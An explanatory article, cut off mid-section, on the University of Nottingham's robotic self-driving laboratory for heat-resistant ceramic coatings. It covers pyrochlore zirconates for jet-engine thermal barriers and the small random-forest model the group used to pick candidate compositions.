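# The University of Nottingham's self-driving laboratory for heat-resistant coatings

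## What the Nottingham team reported in October 2026

The University of Nottingham's self-driving laboratory is a robotic system that prepares ceramic samples in the search for better heat-resistant coatings. Engineers at the university's Centre of Excellence in Coating and Surface Engineering developed it, and the university announced it in October 2026. The system uses two robotic arms, a liquid dispenser, a furnace and purpose-built software to turn liquid ingredients into fired samples. Active learning, a form of machine learning in which the model helps choose the next measurement, suggests which compositions are worth making. The intended product is a thermal barrier coating, a thin ceramic layer that would shield metal parts in jet engines from heat.

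AZoRobotics' *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026) carries the university's statement, dated 27 October. Tanvir Hussain, Professor of Coatings and Surface Engineering, and Mohammadreza Lalegani Dezaki, a research fellow in mechanical and manufacturing engineering, speak for the project. Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) reported that the research paper behind the announcement appeared in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Apart from that paper, public information about the machine comes from the university's statement and news reports that follow it closely.

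According to the University of Nottingham, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported the founding of the centre with a five-year, £2.1 million fellowship. Hussain holds the fellowship, "Advanced ceramics from liquid feedstock for aerospace propulsion", which the university lists as running from 2021 to 2026.

### What makes a laboratory self-driving

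Researchers looking for a new material usually prepare a sample, process it, test it, and use the result to decide what to prepare next. Each round involves many steps and can take a long time. When the fellowship began, Hussain called current ways of discovering and producing materials "wasteful, costly and energy inefficient" in an announcement published by UKARC, an aerospace research consortium.

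In a self-driving laboratory, machines do much of this repetitive work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines such a laboratory as one that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. King describes the work as a cycle. In a ceramics laboratory, the software might start with a model, based on everything learned so far, that estimates how readily each possible composition passes heat. It would choose a composition to try and send the machines instructions, such as how much of each liquid to dispense and how hot to run the furnace. The machines would make the sample and instruments would measure it. The software would then analyse the readings and update the model, so the next round would start from a somewhat better estimate.

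The cycle is a closed loop when results return to the planning software and the next experiment starts without a person in between. This does not require modern AI. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe a chemistry system from 1988 in which a robotic arm moved the materials and a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a substance absorbs, followed the reaction. The system measured the yield, changed either the quantity of one ingredient or the reaction time, and ran the reaction again. More recently, researchers at the University of Chicago automated physical vapour deposition, which makes thin films by letting vaporised material settle on a surface. People usually spend months adjusting the temperature, composition and timing of that process, but the software described in UChicago PME's *Self-driving lab learns to grow materials on its own*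 decides on the next step without a person.

Accounts differ on where the idea began. King traces the architecture to Eve, a drug-discovery robot from 2015, and says that the name "self-driving laboratory" became widespread only later. He also led the papers on Eve's predecessor, Adam, so he is describing a history he took part in. His definition requires only that automated experiments and an optimisation method form a repeating cycle, so the 1988 system appears to qualify as well.

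The definition depends on the distinction between automation and autonomy, which people often conflate, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026). Automation means that machines carry out fixed steps, while autonomy means that software also decides which steps to carry out or which sample to make. Much laboratory robotics is automated but not autonomous. *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot* (Dadfar, Alemdag and Kabay, 2025) describes early high-throughput polymer laboratories in which automated equipment mixed and sampled many reactions in parallel, but human experts used their experience and the literature to choose what to vary.

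Conversely, an algorithm can choose the next composition while a technician weighs, mixes and fires it by hand. Tobias and Wahab therefore favour rating "hardware autonomy" and "software autonomy" separately. Hardware autonomy depends on how much of the physical work runs without people, from a single automated task up to a laboratory where staff only restock, reset and maintain the machines. Software autonomy depends on how many cycles the system completes on its own, who sets the search space (the ingredients and settings open to trial) and who selects experiments from it. In most self-driving laboratories, people set the search space and the software selects the experiments. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes self-driving laboratories as dependent on controlled search spaces.

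Researchers have not agreed on how autonomous a laboratory must be to count as self-driving. King requires a closed feedback loop that includes selecting and interpreting experiments. Tobias and Wahab require at least one complete cycle of the scientific method, with human intervention only when something goes wrong, although they add that systems at this level can perform several cycles and learn from each. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* calls for standards on what a system must do to count as autonomous. Without an agreed standard, a research group can call a laboratory self-driving even if some steps are still manual. The term is therefore weak evidence of how much the Nottingham laboratory does alone, and its equipment and demonstrations are a better guide.

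### The equipment and what it did

The university names four elements:

- two robotic arms;
- a specially designed tool for dispensing liquids;
- laboratory equipment, which includes a high-temperature furnace;
- purpose-built software that coordinates the work.

Robots already do many repetitive laboratory tasks, and furnaces are standard equipment in ceramics laboratories. The team's contribution is mainly in combining them. The university says the difficulty is connecting chemical preparation, sample handling and furnace processing in one reliable workflow. Attwood reports that Dezaki described the aim similarly, as linking operations that people normally perform separately.

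The fellowship's plans had included a similar machine. The University of Nottingham's *What do you know about the fellowship?* describes a "materials discovery apparatus" that dispenses and mixes different compositions and is connected to a machine-learning model that helps pick promising ones. That apparatus was meant to feed a plasma spray, which turns liquid ingredients into a ceramic coating in a jet of very hot gas, whereas the system in the October announcement feeds a furnace. The university does not say whether one developed from the other, but both start with liquids, which a machine can measure and combine in many proportions.

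The team reported two demonstrations of the robotic system. In the first, it ran calibration experiments on the dispensing tool with different liquids, and the university describes the results as accurate. Calibration compares the amount a machine should deliver with the amount it does deliver, so that operators can correct the difference. Testing several liquids matters because a setting that works for a watery liquid may deliver the wrong amount of a thicker one.

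In the second demonstration, the system automatically carried out the sample-making part of the cycle described above. It prepared a precursor solution, a liquid mixture of dissolved metal salts that becomes the ceramic when heated. It then transferred the material for furnace processing, controlled its cooling and retrieved the processed sample. The university's description ends there and does not cover measuring how well the material resists heat.

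The university also reports that, using active learning, the researchers "identified and prepared" several candidate materials with the pyrochlore crystal structure, an ordered arrangement of atoms that interests designers of thermal barrier coatings. It does not say whether the robots made these candidates, or whether the sample from the automated run was one of them. The two reports together therefore do not establish that software chose a material, robots made it, and the result went back to the software, all without human help.

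Hussain's comments support the more cautious reading. He says that reliable operation across the stages of an experiment is a key challenge for self-driving laboratories, particularly when the experiment combines liquid handling with high temperatures, and that the team has addressed an important part of it. He adds that the work "creates opportunities for further integration with intelligent experimental planning and optimization". At least some of the work of connecting the planning software to the robots therefore appears unfinished. In Attwood's report, the researchers similarly call the platform a foundation for more autonomous research.

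Tobias and Wahab argue that software autonomy matters most for the progress of science, because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a human worker could not do, whereas the choice of experiments determines what anyone learns. On that view, a robot that fills a crucible and loads a furnace mainly saves labour. In practice, though, the software depends on the robot's accuracy, because a model can learn correctly only from samples that match their recorded compositions. If the dispenser delivers too little of one metal salt, the measured property belongs to a different material from the one in the database, and the next choice of experiment will rest on a false result. Fox and Martens also caution against treating more autonomy as better in itself, noting that a well-run automated system that follows fixed instructions may be worth more to a shared research facility than a fragile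 autonomous prototype.

### What the announcement leaves out

The statement contains few of the numbers an outside laboratory would need to judge the machine. It describes the dispensing as accurate but gives no margin of error. In a search that compares closely related compositions, an error of one per cent would have very different consequences from an error of ten per cent.

The university also does not say how many samples the system has processed, or how often a run failed. One successful run shows that the stages can work in sequence, but it is little evidence that they will do so reliably, which is the quality Hussain singles out. Small failure rates also add up over a chain of steps. If, for illustration, preparation, transfer, cooling and retrieval each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of one another, all four would succeed in only about 81% of runs, and a person would have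 to deal with the rest. Fox and Martens report that autonomous platforms can cope poorly with clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians handle routinely. Clogs and precipitates are obvious hazards for any machine that dispenses solutions of metal salts.

The statement also omits the running time, so it is hard to assess the claim, reported by Attwood, that the platform could support higher-throughput experimentation. Robots do not make a furnace heat or a sample cool faster. If those stages take up most of a run, any gain in throughput would have to come from working through nights and weekends or from processing several samples at once, and the statement gives no figures for either. The demonstration alone makes a reduction in manual work easier to believe, though its size would depend on how long people spend setting up the machine, cleaning it and fixing faults.

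The team reported a processed sample from the automated run, not a finished coating. The pyrochlores are candidates for investigation. A thermal barrier coating has to stay attached to a metal engine part while protecting it from heat, and the October announcement includes no test of this.

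## Why engines need ceramic heat shields, and why pyrochlores are candidates

A gas turbine becomes more efficient as the gas entering its turbine section gets hotter, but the metal parts there cannot withstand the same rise. Most are made of nickel-based superalloys, which keep their strength at temperatures that would soften ordinary metals. These alloys work at 800 to 1,000 °C, while the incoming gas exceeds 1,500 °C, according to *A Methodological Study on Data Representation for Machine Learning Modelling* (2025), by Chowdhury, Rincón Romero and colleagues, including Hussain and others at the Nottingham centre. *A Review on the Evolution of Thermal and Environmental Barrier Coating Systems* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for advanced engines, with gas at 1,538 to 1,871 °C and a limit of about 1,150 °C for the best alloys, which manufacturers cast as single crystals.

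Cooling air and a ceramic coating together make up the difference. Air flows through channels inside the part and leaves through small holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. According to Ren and colleagues, this film lowers the surface temperature by about 400 °C, but using the air reduces the engine's efficiency somewhat, and the holes weaken the part. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the coating provides a further drop of 100 to 200 °C. The coating only slows the flow of heat, so without cooling air to carry that heat away, the metal would eventually become as hot as the coating's surface.

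### The layers on a coated part

A coated turbine part has four layers, from the outside in:

- **Ceramic topcoat:** the insulating layer, usually between 0.1 and 1 millimetre thick and deliberately porous.
- **Thermally grown oxide:** a film of aluminium oxide, typically 2 to 8 micrometres thick, which forms during service and slows further oxidation.
- **Bond coat:** a metallic layer that holds the ceramic on and supplies the aluminium for the oxide film.
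- **Superalloy:** the part itself, which carries the mechanical load.

The oxide film is necessary because oxygen passes easily through the porous ceramic. The film thickens with time, and beyond a critical thickness it can break away and take the ceramic with it. Clarke, Oechsner and Padture (2012), in *Thermal-barrier coatings for more efficient gas-turbine engines*, put the highest safe temperature for the bond coat at about 1,150 °C. They also note that the gas in modern engines is typically hotter than the melting point of the metal beneath the coating, so losing the coating can endanger the engine.

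### What a lower conductivity would gain

Thermal conductivity measures how readily a material passes heat, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK), so a lower value is better here. For heat flowing steadily through a flat layer, the relation is:

q = k × ΔT ÷ L

Here q is the heat flux (the power crossing each square metre), k is the conductivity, ΔT is the temperature difference between the two faces and L is the thickness. Clarke, Oechsner and Padture give a flux of about 1 million watts per square metre for coatings in service.

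At a heat flux of 1,000,000 W/m², the temperature drop across a coating 250 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 2.0 W/mK is 1,000,000 × 0.00025 ÷ 2.0, or 125 °C. Lowering the conductivity to 1.5 W/mK increases the drop by about 42 °C, to 167 °C. The less conductive ceramic could also provide the original 125 °C drop with a layer only 188 micrometres thick, which would save weight on a spinning blade.

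This simple version overstates the gain because it holds the flux constant. In an engine, the temperatures of the gas and the cooling air are closer to fixed, and a better insulator reduces the flux between them. Suppose the gas is at 1,500 °C, the cooling air at 600 °C and the metal just under the coating at 950 °C. Lowering the coating's conductivity from 2.0 to 1.5 W/mK then reduces the flux by about 4% and the metal's temperature by about 15 °C, while the outer face of the coating becomes about 19 °C hotter. With cooler metal, engineers could extend the part's life, use less cooling air or raise the gas temperature, but the ceramic's surface would have to withstand a higher temperature.

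Clarke, Oechsner and Padture reported in 2012 that engine designers relied on only about half of the temperature increase that existing coatings could allow, because manufacturers could not make the coatings consistently enough.

### Why the standard ceramic stops at about 1,200 °C

Yttria-stabilised zirconia (YSZ) has been the standard coating ceramic since the 1970s. It is zirconium oxide (zirconia) with about 7 to 8% yttrium oxide (yttria) by weight. Pure zirconia makes a poor coating because its crystal structure changes from tetragonal to monoclinic as it cools. This change expands the material by 3 to 5%, enough to crack it.

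Yttria suppresses this change. When a YSZ coating cools quickly during manufacture, it settles into a tetragonal form called t′ (t-prime). This form is metastable, lasting only because the atoms move too slowly to rearrange into a more stable one. It is also unusually tough for a ceramic. Ren and colleagues explain that small regions of the crystal change orientation under stress, absorbing energy that would otherwise extend a crack.

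Above about 1,200 °C, the atoms become mobile enough for the t′ form to separate into yttria-rich and yttria-poor regions. On cooling, the yttria-poor regions can turn monoclinic and expand, much as pure zirconia does. The coating also sinters at these temperatures. Its grains join and its pores close, so it lets more heat through and becomes stiffer.

The limit depends on time as well as temperature. Pan, Phillpot and colleagues (2012), in *Low thermal conductivity oxides*, report that at temperatures above 1,350 °C, monoclinic zirconia takes more than 100 hours to become detectable. *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library* (2026) reports that instability starts to grow at roughly 1,200 to 1,300 °C. The usual figure of 1,200 °C is therefore best read as a limit for long service, since a coating can survive short periods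 above it.

### How molten sand and ash attack the coating

Engines take in sand, dust and volcanic ash with the air. In the hot section, these particles can melt into a glass called CMAS, named after its main ingredients, the oxides of calcium, magnesium, aluminium and silicon. The melting point varies with the source of the dust. *Calcia magnesia alumino silicate (CMAS) corrosion attack* (Nair and Brabazon, 2024) describes a widely used laboratory mixture that melts at 1,240 °C. Melting therefore becomes more common as coating surfaces get hotter.

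Part of the damage is mechanical. The molten glass is runny and spreads easily over YSZ, and capillary action draws it into the pores and cracks. In one estimate that Nair and Brabazon cite, it takes 4 hours to reach a depth of 400 micrometres and 22 hours to reach 1,000. The time rises with the square of the depth, so a thicker coating delays the glass but does not stop it. Once the glass solidifies, the stiffness of the filled part of the coating rises from 40 to around 250 gigapascals. That part can no longer flex with the metal as the engine cools, so it cracks and flakes off.

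The glass also attacks YSZ chemically. It dissolves the zirconia and yttria, and the zirconia recrystallises with too little yttria to keep it stable. The new grains turn monoclinic as they cool. In a test at 1,340 °C, the top 45 micrometres of a coating had begun to undergo this change after 24 hours, and the glass had penetrated the full thickness after 72 hours.

Volcanic ash has a similar composition and can melt at lower temperatures. Nair and Brabazon recount how a British Airways aircraft's engines failed on 24 June 1982 after it flew into an ash cloud from the Galunggung volcano in Indonesia. The aircraft glided before landing safely in Jakarta. Ash can block an engine's cooling holes as well as damage the ceramic.

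### What a replacement must do, and how pyrochlores compare

A replacement for YSZ has to meet several requirements at once, and pyrochlores are among the most closely studied candidates. They are crystals with the formula A₂B₂O₇, where A and B are two kinds of metal atom. In the Nottingham work, A is a mixture of rare-earth metals and B is zirconium, so the materials are also rare-earth zirconates. The rare earths are 17 chemically similar elements: scandium, yttrium and the 15 metals from lanthanum to lutetium.

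The table compares YSZ with these pyrochlores. The YSZ figures come from Ren and colleagues. The pyrochlore conductivity and stability figures come from Pan and colleagues, and the pyrochlore expansion figures come from *Improving Corrosion Resistance of Rare Earth Zirconates to Calcium–Magnesium–Alumina–Silicate Molten Salt*.

| Requirement | Why it matters | YSZ | Rare-earth zirconate pyrochlores |
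|---|---|---|---|
| Low thermal conductivity | Keeps heat from the metal | About 2.3 W/mK | About 1.1–1.7 W/mK at 700–1,200 °C |
| Phase stability | A change of crystal structure can crack the coating | To about 1,200 °C in long service | To at least 1,500 °C for the larger rare earths |
| Thermal expansion close to the metal's | A mismatch strains the coating whenever the engine heats or cools | 10.5–11.5 millionths per °C | 9–11 millionths per °C |
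| Toughness | Stops small cracks from spreading | High for a ceramic | Typically much lower |
| CMAS resistance | Keeps molten glass out of the pores | Poor | Better |

Pyrochlores have the advantage in conductivity, stability and CMAS resistance. They resist CMAS by reacting with it. Ren and colleagues describe a coating of gadolinium and ytterbium zirconate that formed a dense layer within an hour of touching the molten glass. The layer blocked further penetration, and its thickness barely changed between 1 and 100 hours. Clarke, Oechsner and Padture point out that a ceramic that did not react at all might perform worse, because nothing would seal the pores.

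The disadvantages of pyrochlores are their low thermal expansion and low toughness. Chowdhury and colleagues say pyrochlores expand much less than YSZ, but the ranges in the table overlap, so the size of the problem depends on the composition. A typical superalloy expands by about 14 millionths of its length per degree. If free to expand, a metal blade 10 centimetres long would grow by 1.4 millimetres over a rise of 1,000 °C. The same length of YSZ would grow by about 1.1 millimetres, and a pyrochlore at the bottom of the range by about 0.9 millimetres. The coating has to absorb the difference without coming off.

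Ren and colleagues report that coatings of gadolinium zirconate, the best-known pyrochlore in this field, tend to flake off early under severe heating and cooling because their low toughness lets cracks grow. Gadolinium zirconate also reacts with the aluminium oxide film beneath the topcoat.

Engineers avoid both problems by placing a layer of YSZ between the pyrochlore and the metal. The pyrochlore then faces the hot gas and molten glass, while the tougher YSZ sits next to the oxide film. In tests that Ren and colleagues review, such multilayer coatings outlasted single layers of YSZ.

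The pyrochlore gadolinium zirconate is already in commercial use. In *Data-Driven Design and Rapid Evaluation of Novel Thermal Barrier Coatings* (2025), Kaufmann, Sharobem and colleagues at the coatings company Oerlikon Metco name it and YSZ as the two most used coating materials. They add that industry has adopted few of the many other materials that researchers have tried. A new composition would have to improve on gadolinium zirconate as well as YSZ.

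### How atoms carry heat, and how mixing them gets in the way

In ceramics like these, heat travels mainly as vibrations. The bonds between atoms act rather like springs, so when one atom shakes, the motion passes to its neighbours and moves through the crystal as a wave. Physicists call these waves phonons. A standard approximation for the conductivity they produce is:

k = ⅓ × C × v × ℓ

C is the heat capacity per unit volume, v is the speed of the waves, and ℓ is the average distance a wave travels before it scatters. C and v differ only modestly between similar ceramics, so researchers usually try to lower k by shortening ℓ.

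The pyrochlore structure impedes heat flow even without any mixing. Pan and colleagues describe its repeating unit as eight smaller blocks, each with one empty oxygen site. These gaps disturb the waves that carry heat. The large unit also allows many more kinds of vibration, most of them too slow to carry much heat. *The Role of Low-lying Optical Phonons in Lattice Thermal Conductance* (2015) attributes the low thermal conductivity of rare-earth pyrochlores to such slow vibrations, which scatter the faster, heat-carrying waves.

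Mixing different atoms on the same sites adds more irregularities. A heavier atom responds more slowly to a passing wave, and an atom that is too large or too small strains the surrounding bonds and changes their stiffness. Either difference can scatter the wave. Pan and colleagues cite lanthanum zirconate, whose conductivity fell from about 1.55 to 0.9 W/mK when researchers added 30% gadolinium.

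Wright, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Size Disorder as a Descriptor for Predicting Reduced Thermal Conductivity*, tested which kind of difference matters more. They made 22 pyrochlores, 18 of them complex mixtures, and compared the conductivity of each with measures of its disorder. Their size disorder for one set of sites is:

δ = √[Σ xᵢ(1 − rᵢ/r̄)²]

Here xᵢ is the share of each element, rᵢ is the radius of its atoms in the crystal and r̄ is the average radius. An equal mixture of lanthanum (radius 1.16 ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) and gadolinium (1.053) has a size disorder of 4.8%. Replacing the gadolinium with the smaller ytterbium (0.985) raises it to 8.2%. Wright and colleagues calculated δ separately for the A and B sites and combined the two values as the square root of the sum of their squares.

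Thermal conductivity fell as size disorder rose, with a correlation of −0.86. Mass disorder and the number of elements in the mixture predicted it less well. The best samples conducted up to 35% less heat than simple pyrochlores and were about as stiff.

This finding is of limited help to the Nottingham search. Wright and colleagues found that size differences on the B sites had the larger effect, and their lowest conductivity, 1.36 W/mK, came from a sample with titanium, hafnium and zirconium sharing those sites. When zirconium alone fills the B sites, they have no size disorder, and only the rare earths on the A sites can vary. The mechanism is also unsettled. Wright and Luo note in *A Step Forward from High-Entropy Ceramics to Compositionally Complex Ceramics* (2020) that another group attributed low conductivity in a different family of oxides to variation in bond stiffness, and they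 doubt that one simple measure can predict conductivity in every mixture.

Published conductivities for the same composition can also disagree. An earlier study reported 0.76 W/mK for a five-element zirconate, but when Wright and colleagues remade the material, they measured 2.06 W/mK. They suggest that an unknown feature of the earlier sample's internal structure may explain the difference. Pores alone can lower a sample's measured conductivity below that of the solid material, so researchers correct for porosity when they compare compositions.

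### High-entropy mixtures and the size of the search

Researchers often call these mixtures high-entropy ceramics. Entropy measures how thoroughly different atoms are mixed. For one set of sites, it equals −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ in units of the Boltzmann constant, where xᵢ is the fraction of sites occupied by element i. Wright and Luo loosely define a high-entropy ceramic as one with five or more main metals and an entropy above 1.5. Mixing five metals in equal shares gives 1.61, and mixing four gives 1.39.

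A mixture is equimolar if its metals are in equal shares, and non-equimolar otherwise. Five metals in shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% have an entropy of 1.39, about the same as four in equal shares, which puts them in the medium-entropy class. Wright and Luo admit that the boundaries between classes are largely subjective. They prefer the broader term "compositionally complex ceramics", which also covers medium-entropy and non-equimolar mixtures. The Nottingham group calls its non-equimolar materials multi-component ceramics.

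The broader category matters because more entropy does not always lower thermal conductivity. The three high-entropy pyrochlores that Wright and colleagues made all had conductivities of about 2 W/mK, while their best medium-entropy samples were close to 1.4 W/mK. Mixing elements in unequal shares also lets designers use less of a scarce rare earth, a benefit that Chowdhury, Rincón Romero and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Active Learning Driven Materials Discovery for Low Thermal Conductivity Rare-Earth Pyrochlore*.

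Combining several rare earths makes the search much larger. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study that considered 6,188 zirconates with five rare earths in equal shares, which is the number of ways to choose five elements from 17. A laboratory making one sample a day would need 17 years to make them all. If the shares can vary in steps of 5%, with at least 5% of each element, every set of five elements yields 3,876 recipes. That gives about 24 million recipes in total, which would take more than 6,500 years to make at ten samples a day. Kaufmann and colleagues call the wider design problem, with its several competing requirements, "intractable for human intuition alone". Testing every recipe is unnecessary, however, because similar recipes should usually behave alike, so a model can use the results of tested recipes to estimate those of untested ones.

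### Which mixtures form a pyrochlore

Some of these recipes will not produce a pyrochlore, which is an ordered version of a simpler structure called fluorite. The A and B atoms occupy separate, regular positions in a pyrochlore, whereas they share the same positions at random in fluorite. The empty oxygen sites in a pyrochlore are also ordered. A pyrochlore forms only if the A atoms are sufficiently larger than the B atoms. For zirconates, the usual rule is that fluorite forms when the average A radius divided by the B radius is 1.46 or less.

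Zirconium's radius is 0.72 ångströms, so the average A radius must be above about 1.051. The ratios for three rare earths show where the boundary falls:

- **Lanthanum:** 1.16 ÷ 0.72 = 1.61, well inside the pyrochlore range.
- **Gadolinium:** 1.053 ÷ 0.72 = 1.4625, only just inside it.
- **Ytterbium:** 0.985 ÷ 0.72 = 1.37, which gives fluorite.

A mixture can include small atoms if enough large ones balance them. An equal mix of lanthanum and ytterbium has a ratio of 1.49, which passes the test. It also has high size disorder, which should scatter heat well, so it seems that good insulators can satisfy the rule.

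The average doesn't show how widely the individual sizes vary, though, and two of the Nottingham group's mixtures with ratios of about 1.49 still formed both pyrochlore and fluorite. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the rule has held for equimolar high-entropy zirconates in other studies, but their two mixtures were non-equimolar, and how a sample is made can also affect which phase forms.

Fluorite can insulate as well as pyrochlore. Pan and colleagues report that gadolinium zirconate has the same thermal conductivity in either form, and Ren and colleagues describe high-entropy fluorites, made with other metals besides rare earths and zirconium, with conductivities of 0.61 to 0.89 W/mK. A search confined to pyrochlores excludes such materials.

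## Predicting thermal conductivity from about twenty measurements

A small statistical model estimates the thermal conductivity of untested recipes. It is not a language model like those behind chatbots, and it has no general knowledge of chemistry. Its training data are a table of 21 rows, one for each material, which an ordinary laptop could process in seconds.

In a statement carried by AZoRobotics, the university says only that the active learning uses information from previous experiments. The details come from two preprints by the Nottingham group. The first, from September 2025, compares several ways of predicting conductivity, and the second, from November 2025, uses one of them to choose new materials. The same approach probably produced the candidates in the October 2026 announcement, but this is not established.

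Researchers can also calculate conductivity from the physics of a crystal, but this is slow. In the September preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues cite work on another family of materials in which a single calculation took up to 72 hours, while a trained model predicted conductivity almost instantly, to within about 4%.

### The training data

The measurements come from the pyrochlores that Wright and colleagues made for their study of size disorder. They pressed each sample from mixed oxide powders, heated it at 1,600 °C for 24 hours and measured its conductivity at room temperature. Chowdhury and colleagues used this single source for consistency. They left out coatings, whose internal structure varies with the spraying conditions.

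Using measurements from only one laboratory avoids disagreements between laboratories, but any bias in those measurements carries over into every prediction. The model also predicts conductivity at room temperature, whereas a coating works at around 1,000 °C or more, where the materials may rank differently.

The November preprint gives the number of materials as 23 in one place and 21 in another. Wright and colleagues list 22. Chowdhury and colleagues removed one with an unusually high conductivity, 2.88 W/mK, to steer the search towards lower values, which leaves 21. The preprint does not explain the figure of 23, which may include the first two materials that the Nottingham group made itself.

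The 21 materials fall into two groups whose thermal conductivities do not overlap. The ten with some titanium on the B sites range from 1.36 to 1.90 W/mK and average 1.58. The eleven with no titanium there range from 1.97 to 2.29 W/mK and average 2.12. Only three of the 21 have zirconium alone on the B sites, as the Nottingham group's own materials do, and those three lie between 2.04 and 2.14 W/mK.

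### Five numbers for each material

A model of this kind needs every material in the same numerical form. In the November preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues describe each material with five numbers, or descriptors: the mean radius and mean mass of the A atoms, the mean radius and mean mass of the B atoms, and the configurational entropy of the mixture. Listing the share of each element would be more direct, but their search software could only set a range for each number and could not make the shares add up to one.

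The entropy descriptor extends the formula for one set of sites to the whole crystal:

EM = −L × Σₛ Σᵢ aₛ xᵢ ln xᵢ ÷ Σₛ aₛ

Here aₛ is the number of sites of type s in the formula, and xᵢ is the share of those sites that element i fills. The aₛ add up to 11, the number of atoms in A₂B₂O₇. L is the number of site types, which the group sets at 5 by counting the empty oxygen sites as a separate type.

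Take a zirconate whose A sites are 60% lanthanum and 40% ytterbium, (La₀.₆Yb₀.₄)₂Zr₂O₇:

- **Mean A radius:** 0.6 × 1.16 + 0.4 × 0.985 = 1.090 ångströms
- **Mean A mass:** 0.6 × 138.9 + 0.4 × 173.0 = 152.6 atomic mass units
- **Mean B radius and mass:** 0.72 ångströms and 91.2 units, the values for zirconium
- **Entropy:** 5 × 2 × 0.673 ÷ 11 = 0.61

In the last line, 0.673 is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4). The B sites add no entropy, because a single element fills them. Most of the group's own entropy values are about 0.17 higher than this method gives, perhaps because they include a term for the empty oxygen sites. A constant difference would not change how the model ranks materials.

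The five descriptors don't include size disorder, the measure that best predicted conductivity in Wright and colleagues' data. If the A sites instead held 35% lanthanum and 65% gadolinium, the mean radius would again be 1.090 ångströms, and the mean mass (150.8 units) and entropy (0.59) would be nearly the same as before. But the size disorder would be 4.7% instead of 7.9%. The descriptors therefore barely distinguish these two materials, which may conduct heat quite differently.

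The Nottingham group later made the lanthanum–ytterbium zirconate and measured its thermal conductivity as 1.506 W/mK. A model retrained on a larger dataset had predicted 1.915 W/mK, and the difference is one of the largest errors that Chowdhury and colleagues list. The missing descriptor could explain the error, but one case is not enough to show that it does.

### How a random forest makes a prediction

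The November model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts materials by a series of yes-or-no rules. To build one, the software tries many cut-off values for each descriptor and keeps the split that makes the conductivities within each group most similar. It then splits each group in the same way.

On these data, a mean B radius of about 0.69 ångströms is a natural first split. Titanium is the smallest of the B metals, so this cut-off separates the ten materials containing it from the other eleven. To predict the conductivity of a new material, the software follows the rules down to a final group and averages the measured conductivities of the training materials in that group.

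A single tree can change a great deal if one row of a small table changes. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging:

1. The software draws 21 rows at random from the table, returning each row before the next draw. Some rows come up several times, and on average about a third do not come up at all.
2. It builds a tree from those rows.
3. It repeats both steps for every other tree, with a fresh draw each time.
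4. For a new material, it collects one prediction from each tree and takes the mean.

The November forest has ten trees, whose final groups can each contain as few as one material. Each tree therefore usually predicts the measured conductivity of one of Wright and colleagues' samples, and the forest averages these ten predictions.

The group uses the spread among the trees' predictions as the uncertainty. If seven trees predict 2.1 W/mK and three predict 1.7, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.18. If all ten predict 1.98, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The group uses both the mean and the standard deviation to score candidates by expected improvement.

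This is only a rough guide to the likely error. *High-Dimensional Materials and Process Optimization using Data-driven Experimental Design* (2017) uses a more careful method that also takes account of which training rows went into which tree. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a commercial platform for materials development, checks uncertainties by dividing each error by the predicted uncertainty. If the uncertainties are sound, about two-thirds of the results should lie between −1 and 1. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) found that correcting the raw uncertainties greatly improved them on all seven of its additional materials datasets. The Nottingham preprint reports no such correction.

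A forest also cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data. The limit is tighter for the materials the group wants. If a tree begins by separating out the titanium samples, its prediction for any zirconium-only material must come from the other eleven samples, so it cannot fall below 1.97 W/mK. Trees that draw on the same few rows tend to agree, so their spread can be small even when the forest's prediction is wrong.

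### How the group measured the error

A model can reproduce its training data closely and still predict new materials badly, so a fair test needs materials that it has not been trained on. The group had only 21 materials, and setting some aside permanently would have left fewer for training, so they used leave-one-out cross-validation. The software removes one material, trains the model on the other 20 and predicts the thermal conductivity of the one it removed. It does this 21 times, leaving out each material once.

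Two figures summarise the results. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses:

MAE = Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ÷ N

Here yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it and N is the number of materials. The second figure, R², compares the model with a flat guess:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here, ȳ is the average of the measured values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, predicting ȳ every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative value. Because R² squares the errors, one very bad prediction can largely determine its value.

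The table compares Chowdhury and colleagues' September results with those of two simple rules, applied to the same 21 measurements with the same leave-one-out procedure.

| Method | Information used | Mean absolute error (W/mK) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other materials | None | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| Average of the materials with, or without, titanium | Whether titanium is present | 0.13 | 0.75 |
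| Gaussian process | Share of each element | 0.209 | −1.255 |
| Random forest | Share of each element | 0.117 | 0.776 |
| Random forest | Crystal descriptors | 0.112 | 0.781 |
| Crystal graph neural network | Atoms and their neighbours | 0.029 | 0.97 |

The titanium rule has the benefit of hindsight because it was drawn from all the data, but it shows that most of the random forest's accuracy could come from a single fact about each material. The forest in the November preprint did slightly better than the September ones, with an error of 0.102 W/mK and an R² of 0.836, but its data fall into the same two clusters. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it can rank zirconium-only materials against each other.

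### Why the Gaussian process did badly

A Gaussian process predicts a new material's conductivity from the known results, giving more weight to similar materials. A formula called a kernel measures similarity, and a length setting in the kernel controls how quickly similarity falls as recipes differ more. The method also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows as the new material gets further from the known ones. These properties make it a common choice for active learning.

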